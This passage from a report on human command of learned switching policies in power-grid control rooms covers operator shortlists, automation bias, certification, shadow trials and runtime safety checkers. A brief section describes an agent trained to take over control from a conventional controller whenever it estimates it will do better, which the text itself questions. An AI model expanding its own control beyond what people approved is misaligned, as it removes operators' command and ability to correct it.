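TenneT first deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist of plans instead of a new list every day. Calculating a new list daily took too long, and a daily list of unfamiliar plans could overload the operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they apply it. Each day the tool calculates only how the shortlisted plans would perform under the new forecast. Engineers run the full search separately on past days and revise the shortlist about once a month, after going through the new plans with operators.

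A fixed list may lack the ideal plan for an unusual day. But an operator who has seen a plan work several times knows what to expect from it and what to check. Familiarity would matter even more with learned policies. A network company could copy TenneT's arrangement by keeping the same few policies for months and showing operators each morning how each would perform on that day's forecast.

GridOptions was in use in October 2025, but Koster's *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025) described it as still "in an early stage of development". TenneT has since sped up its grid calculations at least tenfold with a new platform, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). The article does not say whether GridOptions runs on it. Faster computing could remove one reason for the fixed shortlist, but operators would still need time to get to know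 new plans.

### A congestion event nobody forecast

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koster watched eight operators in a TenneT control room during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. Koster's mentor at TenneT is the GridOptions paper's first author. Each operator had six screens. GridOptions was one of many tools, and operators compared its options with their own judgement.

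During one event, a line's loading rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion on it. When the loading reached 120%, the senior operator simulated two switching options, and neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long. The operator isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but sacrificed N-1 security, and then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero production but was generating 70 megawatts.

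GridOptions could hardly have helped, because it prepares its options from forecasts. This is an argument for learned policies, which respond to the measured state of the grid, but only if their training included similar surprises.

During such events, operators sometimes watched little except the line-loading bars, and further information about long-term strategy got in their way. They need to choose among options earlier, when they have time to think. They also checked forecasts against several other sources before acting, because they bear the responsibility. An option without reasons adds to this checking. These observations come from only two half-shifts in one room, but they fit the worry about overload that led TenneT to a fixed list.

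Operators could not ask GridOptions to try a variation on a plan. Koster designed a screen on which they could keep part of a plan, request new plans built around it, and track several plans as the forecasts changed. In one illustration, two plans initially solve the predicted congestion, but one no longer works under a later forecast. The same display would suit learned policies, because an operator could see at noon that the policy chosen that morning had become a poor choice.

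A control-room researcher and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, both TenneT experts, reviewed the design in one-hour sessions and liked that it gives a view over time. Staff shortages prevented a test with operators, so nobody knows whether the design would help them choose better.

### How much time the choice leaves

Two European companies are testing ToOp, a topology tool from Elia Group. Westerbeck and colleagues report that planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to find switching measures by hand, and those in Belgium aim for under 30. The tool therefore has to deliver its options within 15 minutes, which leaves about 30 minutes for review in Germany and 15 in Belgium. A planner reviewing 20 options would have 90 seconds for each in Germany and 45 in Belgium.

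According to Elia Group's documentation, a user evaluates the proposals that remain after an accurate power flow check. This review matters because the tool does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, so people must order those studies where necessary. If a proper review takes five minutes, a Belgian planner can manage three options. The length of the list should depend more on the time available for checking than on the number of good options.

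Westerbeck and colleagues also explain why they show several options. More switching reduces redispatch but takes the grid further from the arrangement operators know well. Nobody can reliably quantify that loss of familiarity and security, so the tool shows the trade-off and leaves the judgement to operators.

A tool that returns a single best plan has to assume how much operators' effort should count, or ignore it. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested a method of this kind on 71 past days with German transmission companies. The method cut the simulated volume of redispatch by about 7%, but operators said that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort of, for example, coordinating with power station staff. A list of options would help them if it included a slightly worse plan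 that needed fewer phone calls.

### Choosing a trained agent for a satellite

People come closer to choosing among learned policies in a US Air Force research programme. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that learned by trial and reward to steer one satellite around another and inspect it. The work took place in simulation and in a laboratory where drones stood in for satellites. In the prototype interface, an operator selects one of several trained agents by how it weights the objectives. One agent might save fuel, for example, while another is more aggressive.

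The team had hoped to let operators change the weights during a mission and had trained an agent that could follow such changes, but judged the method too immature for the interface. Once operators have selected an agent, they have few ways to direct it. They have far more control over a separate safety filter, which checks each action and corrects it if necessary. They can rank the filter's limits, change their values and switch some off. They can also override the agent with scripted commands.

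Most of the operator's control during a mission comes from the limits and the override. The initial choice of agent still matters, but the operator makes it only once, before seeing how the mission develops. A grid operator who picked a policy at six in the morning would be in the same position unless the company allowed changes during the day.

The interface draws the satellite's probable path under each option, and operators can also enter their own plan. The drawn path is informative because a satellite's motion is fairly predictable. The equivalent for a grid would be to simulate each policy on the day's forecast and on several variations of it, such as wind arriving three hours early, because the policy will react to whatever happens. Hobbs and colleagues leave tests with operators to future work.

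### One recommendation or several

An operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and people tend to accept too readily. A list of options makes operators compare them, but if the software marks one as the best, they may simply take it.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different kind of help, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person says which options they are considering, and the software gives the evidence for and against each without recommending one. Suppose that on a windy day an operator is considering a policy that switches little. The software might show that the policy kept every line within its limits on 38 of 40 similar days, but reacted too late on the other two, when the wind came early. The operator would then see the same kind of evidence about a policy that switches more.

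The GridOptions table shows each plan's weak hours as well as its good ones, but the operator still has to work out what counts against a plan.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that people who received evidence for and against each possible answer decided more accurately, and relied less on the AI, than people who received a recommendation. Those who received the evidence were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right.

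In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked 2,751 people to classify images with the help of a short list of likely answers. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also give an answer outside it, so a good shortlist can evidently protect people from their own mistakes. But each image had one correct answer, and the method controlled how often the list contained it. Nobody can give a comparable assurance for a list of grid policies, where the right choice depends on what people value and every option may be bad on a given day. The result supports careful shortlisting but is a poor reason to stop operators from rejecting the whole list.

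Long lists may also put people off choosing. In the best-known experiment, by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But a 2010 review by Scheibehenne and colleagues of 50 experiments found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. So a list of 20 or 30 plans is not necessarily too long. TenneT's difficulty was that the plans were unfamiliar and each took time to understand. Trained operators may also handle longer lists than shoppers or image classifiers can, but they have much more to lose from a bad choice.

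### Making a set of policies easier to compare

Training can produce dozens of policies, and operators can tell little from scores alone about how each one behaves. Two policies with the same average loading and number of switchings may change different substations. *Navigating Trade-offs* (2024), by Osika and colleagues, therefore groups learned policies by their behaviour as well as their results, much as GridOptions groups plans by the substations they change. An operator can first choose a group and then compare the few policies in it.

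A summary can show how a single policy behaves by picking out the moments when its choice matters most. In 2018 Dan and Ofra Amir introduced a method that gives each state s an importance:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. On a quiet night, the best action might be worth 100 and the worst 98, so the importance is 2. In a storm with two lines near their limits, the values might be 100 and 20. The importance is then 80, so the summary shows the storm.

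Relying on Q is a weakness for safety because Q is the policy's own estimate. If Q is wrongly high for every action in a dangerous moment, that moment gets a low importance and is left out of the summary. Engineers would need to add situations that they or the operators consider dangerous.

An operator choosing between two policies mainly needs to know where they differ. In *"I Don't Think So"*, Amitai and Amir (2022) find states where two agents would take different actions, follow each agent for some steps from those states, and show the cases where the outcomes diverge most. People who saw these cases were better at identifying the superior agent than people who saw a separate summary of each agent. If two grid policies agree on 280 of a day's 288 decisions, the operator can concentrate on the other eight.

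Software can also learn people's preferences by asking them to compare options. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method for people who cannot state their preferences in advance but would find a large set of policies overwhelming. During training, the method shows a person pairs of behaviours, asks which is better, and uses the answers to direct its search for policies. The tests included a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to run in a way people preferred, and the design of a system of small local power grids.

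In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), the user picks a favourite from the whole current set of policies after each round of training. The algorithm then looks for policies that improve on the favourite, though the user can go back to an earlier one. It reached a preferred policy faster than ordinary methods when the user cared much more about one objective than the others, but it could get stuck when no small change brought an improvement. The tests used a formula in place of a human user, so they didn't account for fatigue or changes of mind.

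Such methods can misinterpret people's answers if they are based on the wrong model of preference. In the earlier example, an operator who needed a score of at least 5 on both security and few switchings would prefer the compromise policy B to both A and D, although no weighted sum ranks B first. Software that models preferences as a weighted sum would have to treat one of these two sensible answers as a mistake, and might steer training towards A or D. This is another reason to ask operators about their minimum requirements first.

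In a control room, a policy tuned to one operator's answers on a calm afternoon may also not suit a colleague on a stormy night. A network company would do better to use the answers to decide which policies to train, and still give operators several to choose from.

### Who writes the list

Choosing from a list gives a person little control if somebody else decides what goes on it. Before a TenneT operator sees any plan, engineers have decided that a plan may open at most three couplers, that five objectives count, and how the tool picks a few plans from each group. An operator who would accept a fourth open coupler on a bad day never sees that option. A search can also miss options by accident, as the evolutionary algorithm did when Groeneveld and colleagues tested it against an exact method. A company could even steer the choice deliberately by listing its preferred plan next to two obviously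 worse ones. On this view, the people who set the objectives and the shortlist are really in command, and the operator only signs off on a plan.

But operators can share in both decisions. TenneT discusses new plans with its operators before revising the list, and it added features to the screen at their request, such as a mark on switches that nobody can operate remotely. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) turned survey responses into operational constraints for such tools.

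Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, present a prototype that lets an operator fix, edit, add or forbid a switching action and run the optimiser again. They demonstrated it over a 12-hour period on a test grid modelled on Germany in 2037. The optimiser's first solution cut its measure of cost by 47.3% but needed 76 switching actions, which they did not expect operators to accept. For the last seven hours, the solution kept alternating between two similar arrangements. Keeping either one throughout those hours raised the cost measure by at most 0.5% and made most of the switching unnecessary. The optimiser had not found this compromise because it did not count the effort of switching.

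The lead engineer in Koster's evaluation questioned whether operators need this much involvement, and thought an optimiser should ideally do the job by itself once people have constrained it properly. That may be right in principle, but constraining it properly is hard. Of the 14 kinds of constraint that Gardner and colleagues list, only four can go directly into the usual optimisation models. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the order of switching, staff availability and the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout. Operators know about many of these constraints, so a list made without them is likely to be worse as well as less legitimate.

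The reply works better for plans than for learned policies, because an operator can edit a plan in minutes, whereas a new policy needs training and testing. Operators would have to influence the list of policies weeks earlier, at regular reviews where they can ask for a different trade-off, reject a policy, and see which ones the engineers dropped and why. If they can't reject a policy, they are only being consulted. Even with that power, the operator on duty may not have attended the review, and has to work with a list that colleagues helped to write. This limits the operator's command, though less than a list written entirely by engineers or a supplier would.

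### What the operator needs to see

Operators need to see how each policy performs in different situations, because an average can hide occasional overloads. Suppose one policy keeps the most heavily loaded line at 80% of its limit on 95 of 100 test days, but overloads it to 120% on the other five. A second policy keeps it at 85% every day. The first has the better average, 82%, despite the overloads. If those all happened on days of strong wind, an operator could reasonably choose the first policy in calm weather, but only if the screen shows results by weather.

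The operator also needs to see each policy's worst result, what led to it and how many days the engineers tested. The number of days matters because a policy that never failed in 20 independent test days could still fail on as many as 14% of days, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 days without a failure, that upper limit falls to 1%.

Each policy should come with the conditions under which its results hold: which lines were in service, what range of wind and demand the tests covered, and how old the forecast is. The screen should warn the operator when current conditions fall outside these. It should also list the checks that nobody has made. As Groeneveld and colleagues point out, a plan with no overloads in the simplified calculation may still have problems with voltage, stability or protection.

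Finally, the list has to include the option of using none of the policies, with the same figures as the other entries. GridOptions does this for plans by giving the default arrangement its own row. With learned policies, "none" could mean leaving the grid in its default arrangement or having the operators run it with their existing tools. The second is harder to simulate, but the company has records of how its operators handled similar days and can show those results on the same screen.

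## Who should hold command, and can people exercise it?

"Operator selection" can also mean choosing who the operators are. A well-designed screen does little good if the person reading it lacks the training to compare policies or the authority to reject them all. Several people share command of a learned policy, and some of them never work in the control room.

### Four levels of command

A network company has to make at least four kinds of decisions about learned policies. In the table below, "approved set" means the policies the company has cleared for use, and "shift lead" means the senior operator on duty.

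| Who | Decides | Must know | Needs the authority to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether the company uses learned policies, and for what | The main risks, the alternatives, and whether staff could still run the network without the policies | Refuse, and pay for the staff and training that a yes requires |
| Engineers | Which policies join the approved set, and within which limits | Each policy's reward, training data and worst test results | Reject a policy, even late in a project |
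| Shift lead | Which approved policy runs now, if any | The forecast, planned maintenance, who is on duty, and how the policies differ | Choose any of them or none, without asking the finance department |
| Operator | Whether to stop the policy | The state of the network, the signs that a policy is outside its tested conditions, and how to carry on without it | Stop it at once, without permission |

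This division fits existing practice fairly well. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid companies already name a lead operator in advance, by region or by escalation rules. In air traffic control, the final decision usually rests with one supervisor or controller. Mussi and colleagues add that managers and regulators also need to understand an AI model, to decide about its use or to investigate an accident. A board member should know what the policy's reward favours, how the policy failed in tests and what would happen on a day without it, but doesn't have to know how a neural network works.

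People lower down can't easily repair a mistake made at the top. If a board approves learned policies to halve the night shift, an operator who presses the stop button will have too few colleagues to run the grid. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision-making, similarly argues that an army can misuse AI through decisions at senior level, even if no individual operator trusts the machine too much.

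It is less clear whether one person should both choose a policy and decide when to stop it. Someone who picked a policy at six in the morning may be slow to admit at ten that it was the wrong one, and a colleague with no stake in the choice might notice the mistake sooner. But the person who chose the policy knows best why they chose it and what would make it a bad choice. Separating the roles seems better where staffing allows, provided the operator can stop the policy without first persuading the shift lead. An operator who expects blame for a needless stop will hesitate, so the company also has to treat such stops as normal.

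Each level of command should be able to restrict what the level above has allowed, but never to extend it. A shift lead could reject every approved policy but not run an unapproved one, and an operator could stop a policy but not loosen its limits.

### Certification and training today

EU transmission companies certify their own operators. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), nobody may work unsupervised in real-time operation until a nominated representative of the company has certified them. Candidates must pass a written, oral or practical assessment. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the company can extend it on criteria it sets. The company also decides what counts as competent, though regulators may ask to see the exam records.

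Training must include supervised on-the-job work and practice in a simulated control room, with scenarios based on real and simulated conditions. It covers restoring the grid, responding to exceptional situations and managing stress. Companies also train with others at least once a year on problems that cross their borders.

The regulation, as adopted in 2017, does not mention AI, but it requires companies to review their training every year, or after a significant change to the system, and to pay particular attention to new technologies. A company that introduced learned policies without updating its training would probably be in breach. But the regulation doesn't specify what operators should learn about these policies, and a five-year certificate could remain valid while a policy is retrained several times.

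North American operators instead take an outside exam from NERC, which has separate exams for different jobs, including transmission operator. The exam outlines listed on NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)* date from June 2023. NESO found few companies using machine learning for switching even in late 2025, so the exams are unlikely to test how to supervise it.

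NERC's training standard, PER-005, may do more. Each company must list the real-time tasks its operators perform and train them for those tasks. When it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that they can do it. Choosing among policies would presumably count as a new task, but operators could be doing it for almost six months before anyone checked that they were able to.

Air traffic controllers in the EU hold a personal licence from a national authority, under a regulation from 2015. They also need an endorsement, valid for at most three years, for the place where they work. To keep it, they must work a minimum number of hours and take refresher training that includes emergencies. Grid companies could adopt a similar rule on hours by requiring operators to spend some time running the network without a learned policy.

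No scheme in these sectors seems to test knowledge of AI tools yet, and the schemes concentrate on the control room. The EU's grid rules require planners to be trained but not certified, and they set no qualification for board members or for the engineers who would approve a policy. The AI Act's competence duty doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the people who oversee a system in use.

### Bainbridge's argument

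A certificate shows that someone could do the job on the day of the exam. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes that ability hard to maintain. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but people still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

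Taking over from an automated system is harder than doing the job all along. People keep a skill by using it, and someone who only watches gets no practice. Manual operators also build up a picture of the process as they work, while someone supervising has to put one together after the alarm. Because machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, the person taking over also needs more skill than routine work demands.

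Watching the machine isn't easy either. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that people can't attend properly to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. If a company installed the machine because it decides better than people do, the person watching it has no good way to tell whether its decisions are right.

The automated plants of 1983 still relied on staff who had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Grid operators are in a similar position now. They could take over from a learned policy because they have spent years finding switching actions themselves, but someone hired in 2035 might never have done so. Bainbridge saw a final irony in that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

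Automation may still make a system safer overall. A policy that prevents a hundred ordinary overloads may be worth having even if operators respond clumsily to the one it can't handle. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping with failures. The harm was most likely where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as a learned policy does.

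### Bias, skill decay and slow takeover

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, despite better evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended something that reliable gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

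Operators may be less gullible than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Three others tested experts on tasks from their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies without the bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so one of its counts is wrong, but the pattern is clear enough.)

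The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* offers similar evidence, since participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. Training may explain this, though the two groups surely differ in other ways. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice from an algorithm. If a company teaches operators only to distrust a policy, they could stop it too often.

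In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey about a collision-avoidance assistant for ships, professionals valued the support but worried about overreliance and loss of expertise. Their trust in the assistant stayed stable across scenarios, even though their ratings of its explanations varied. This is slightly worrying, because trust ought to fall when a system gives poorer explanations. But the survey measured attitudes, and people may act differently on a ship's bridge or in a control room.

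Recent evidence of skill decay comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, still working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of patients, a relative drop of about a fifth. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

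Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A grid operator's work relies mostly on mental skills like these, so an operator who remembers how to open a circuit breaker may still forget which one to open.

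Takeover times vary widely even for simple tasks. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when asked to do so with no emergency. A grid operator has much more to work out than a driver, so takeovers will be slower, and a company has to plan for its slowest operator.

### A simulated control room in 2024

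Experiments in control rooms are scarce, partly because AI decision support there is "still in its infancy" (Leyli-abadi and colleagues). In one of the closest studies, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 students handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI panel that named the likely cause of a fault, even before the alarm, and used reinforcement learning to recommend an exact control setting.

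The AI group reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, students with the AI struggled to recover the plant and to follow the AI's recommendations precisely. The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, but those in it who followed the recommendations more closely were more aware of the situation, so the panel did not simply make people stop paying attention.

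The paper contradicts itself on the main points. It reports higher overall performance without the AI in its results, but with the AI in its discussion. It also concludes that situation awareness rose, although its results show that it fell. Even the group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48, which does not match the stated total. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the students knew little about chemical engineering. At most, the experiment suggests that an aid can save time and effort while reducing awareness, as Onnasch and colleagues also found.

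### Does choosing policies instead of actions help?

In none of these experiments did people choose among learned policies, so for now the answer depends on argument.

Choosing a policy should weaken automation bias, because it replaces a long run of routine approvals with one decision. In the morning, before anything has gone wrong, a shift lead can compare several policies, with test results for each. The work may also be more satisfying, because deciding how much switching to accept on a stormy day is a better role than clicking "approve". Mussi and colleagues warn that current AI tools often leave people with more monotonous monitoring, and argue that the tasks left to people should form a role that makes sense to them.

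The change looks harmful to operators' skill and awareness. An operator who approves every action at least sees each change to the grid and thinks about its effect, however briefly. Once a policy is running, the operator may not look at any of these changes. By the afternoon the policy may have moved a dozen connections, and an operator who took over would start from an arrangement that nobody in the room had set up.

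Choosing policies is also hard to learn from experience. Suppose a shift lead works 150 shifts a year and chooses one of four policies for each shift. If each policy behaves badly on one day in 50, the shift lead will see about three bad days a year, which is less than one per policy on average. The shift lead also never sees how the other three policies would have done that day. The company could fix part of this by simulating the unchosen policies on the day's actual data and showing the shift lead the results the next morning.

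Choosing policies probably means that operators rubber-stamp less but also get less practice. A simulator experiment could measure both. Over the same simulated weeks, one group of certified operators would approve each action and another would choose a policy for each shift. Engineers would then make the policy fail without warning and record how long each group took to notice and to bring the grid back within its limits. They would need to repeat the test months later, because skills take time to fade.

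### Remedies with some evidence

Practice with failures seems to work better than warnings about them. In 2008 Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people on a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might, though the training did not remove the problem entirely. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed events that the aid failed to report. A simulator course for learned policies should therefore include policies that do nothing when they ought to act, as well as policies that act badly. Bainbridge pointed out, however, that unforeseen failures cannot be simulated.

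Short periods of manual work can help too. Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display during a simulated flight while they did other tasks. At first they were poor at noticing automation failures. After doing the engine task by hand for ten minutes, they caught significantly more failures once the automation was back on. Since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A grid company could do the same by running one shift in ten without a learned policy, which would give an operator with 150 shifts a year 15 shifts of practice. The company would choose calm days, so operators would still need the simulator to practice for storms, and redispatch would cost somewhat more on the manual days.

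Adding people helps less than one might expect. Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow bad advice. Giving people time to think may help more. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves first or wait before seeing it. Participants also liked these designs less, so operators may well complain about having to think before they see a recommendation.

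A shift lead needs time to think, and the roster has to provide it. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Paying the shift lead for a half-hour overlap on each of three shifts would cost an hour and a half of salary a day. The shift lead could then compare a few policies against the new forecast while the outgoing shift still runs the grid. The overlap wouldn't help in a sudden overload like the one Koster watched at TenneT, when the operator needs to know beforehand whether to trust the running policy or stop it.

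## How would a control room run several learned policies under human command?

A control room with several learned policies would repeat a cycle of decisions. No network company seems to have run the whole cycle yet, but people have tried or planned most of its steps in grids, air traffic control, factories and buildings.

| Step | Who decides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a policy to the approved set | Engineers, once the board has agreed to the use | Tests on past days and rare events, then a trial |
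| Fix the operating limits | Engineers; the shift lead may tighten them | A checker outside the policy |
| Select a policy for a period | Shift lead | A simulation of each approved policy on the forecast |
| Run it | Nobody, except for actions that the company reserves for approval | The checker, and a list of what the policy has changed |
| Switch to another policy | Shift lead | A simulated transition and a minimum running time |
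| Hand back to people | Operator | Early alarms and a fallback that needs no AI |
| Review | Engineers and operators together | Logs, and simulations of the policies nobody chose |

### Admission tests

Engineers would first test a candidate policy on recorded days that it did not train on. They would test the method it would replace on the same days, because any controller can look good in an easy month. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a similar comparison into their competition controller, which adopts new settings only if they score significantly better than the old ones on the same scenarios. Even with this rule, ten week-long scenarios can be too few to choose between policies. The controller adopted settings that scored 16.5 points higher on ten scenarios but only 0.78 higher on 208 unseen ones, a difference that could be chance.

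Engineers also have to test the policy on the computers that will run it. The same controller estimates how opening a line would shift the flows. In the team's own tests, it updated these estimates whenever the grid's arrangement changed, but on the competition's platform it kept using those for the starting arrangement because the platform handled one piece of software differently. Computers can also differ in speed. One agent failed its first test in Project Bluebird, a British research project on AI for air traffic control, and CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control companies, attributed the failure to processing power.

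Engineers need to simulate rare events. If a storm that takes out two lines comes once in three years, a month of records has about a 1 in 36 chance of including one. In simulation, engineers can place a past storm on a day with higher demand, or take out lines that stayed up in the real storm.

A simulator's score can miss faults that an experienced controller would notice. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts, for AI agents, the exam that trainees take at NATS, the British air traffic company. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam uses three different half-hour ones. Instructors write reports on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor considers the reports together, and an agent passes only if it is satisfactory in all four areas.

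An agent called Hawk failed in every area in January 2025. By August it passed in all except safety. It had kept all aircraft far enough apart, so a score that counted only losses of separation would have been perfect, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. A similar standard would suit grids. After each action, the network should stay within its limits for as long as an operator needs to take over, even if nobody does anything.

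Hawk follows rules written by people, and the other agent that took the exam uses optimisation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that the project also has agents based on reinforcement learning, but gives no exam results for them. The exam also depends on the examiners' judgement. When at least seven instructors marked the same 19 runs, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, so a company should not rely on a single examiner. The instructors marked agents about as consistently as they marked human trainees.

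### Trials beside the existing controller

In a shadow trial, a policy receives live data and calculates actions that are not carried out. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in *Aerospace America* that data flows only out of the operations room, so the agent cannot send instructions to real aircraft. The agent instructs simulated aircraft instead, and researchers compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

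A shadow trial cannot show what the policy's actions would have done to the real system. If the policy would have moved a connection at 09:05 and the operator did not, the policy's 09:10 decision is based on the grid as the operator left it. A day's trial therefore tests 288 separate five-minute decisions, but not how they would work in sequence. A simulation can continue from the policy's action, as in Bluebird, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes an "advisor mode" that runs a controller alongside records of past production and uses the controller's own model to predict what its advice would have achieved, so an error in the model can make bad advice look good.

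Some live use is therefore necessary. *From Data to Valves* (2026), about heating and cooling in buildings, acknowledges that its controllers have run only in shadow and that any saving still needs to be confirmed. It plans a pilot that runs the new controller on alternate days. A grid company could do the same in one region, after a period in which operators approve each action. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar sequence for cooling data centres: simulation, a physical test rig, shadow operation, and then supervised control of a non-critical part. In September 2026, the American aviation regulator began using an AI tool for air traffic planning, but only around Washington, and staff are supposed to review every suggestion, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

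Engineers should set the conditions for moving to the next stage before the trial starts. *BALLAST* (2026) does this for a proposed defence that keeps changing an industrial plant's settings to confuse attackers. The system runs in shadow mode for 14 days and must predict the plant accurately for seven days in a row. It then makes real changes for 14 days, with doubled safety margins and at least four minutes between changes instead of two. Any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration and alerts the operator. To pass, the system must make 5,000 changes without a violation. At four-minute intervals, these take almost 14 days. For a grid, 5,000 changes made in the same two weeks of weather would be much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent tests.

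"Shadow mode" can also mean training an agent beside a conventional controller and letting the agent take control whenever it estimates that it will do better, as in Gassert and Althoff's *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024). In one version, the agent outputs an extra number and takes over when that number passes a threshold. In another, the software compares the agent's own estimates of the two actions' values. Gassert and Althoff tested this on a simple task in which a point must get around an obstacle that the conventional controller cannot avoid. Over time, the agent is meant to take over in more and more situations.

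An agent that chose how much of a power grid's operation to control would be making a decision that human-in-command reserves for people. A company could still automate a takeover by the agent under conditions that engineers have approved, such as "only while every line is below 90% of its limit". *From Data to Valves* plans for its controller to be demoted automatically. Automatic demotion still leaves people to decide whether to use the software, provided it can never promote itself and someone is ready to take over.

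### How a runtime checker works

Even an approved policy can choose a bad action, so the operating limits need a separate program to enforce them. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the policy's proposed action and the latest measurements.
2. It applies the action in a simulation and calculates the flow on every line. It can also remove important lines one at a time, to test N-1 security.
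3. It compares the results with the limits.
4. If they are acceptable, the action goes ahead. If not, the checker blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

The checker should not depend on machine learning. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers this use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a checker on a simulated grid of 14 substations. Each of 20 runs included a forced line loss and lasted at most 200 steps. The controllers included an ordinary learned policy and a two-level controller, in which a learned policy chose a general switching goal and a lower level carried it out.

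| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with checker | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with checker | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The checker tripled the ordinary policy's survival but did not keep the lines within their limits. According to the paper's appendix, when the checker blocked an action, it took no other action in its place, and a grid that has just lost a line may overload if nobody acts. The main text instead describes a search for the nearest safe action. The two-level policy with the checker did best, but the checker intervened only once in four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Malik did not report this test for the two-level policy without a checker, which would have shown how much the policy contributed.

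Results on a grid of 118 substations were less striking. The ordinary policy survived all 200 steps without a checker, and its highest loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level policy with a checker. This test does not support Malik's conclusion that ordinary policies are insufficient for safety-critical grids.

Frequent blocking also undermines the operator's choice. The checker blocked 23.6 actions in 158 steps, or about one in seven, so an operator who had selected that policy for its balance of switching and redispatch would have got a different balance. Engineers therefore need to test each policy together with its checker and show operators how often the checker intervenes.

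### What a checker misses

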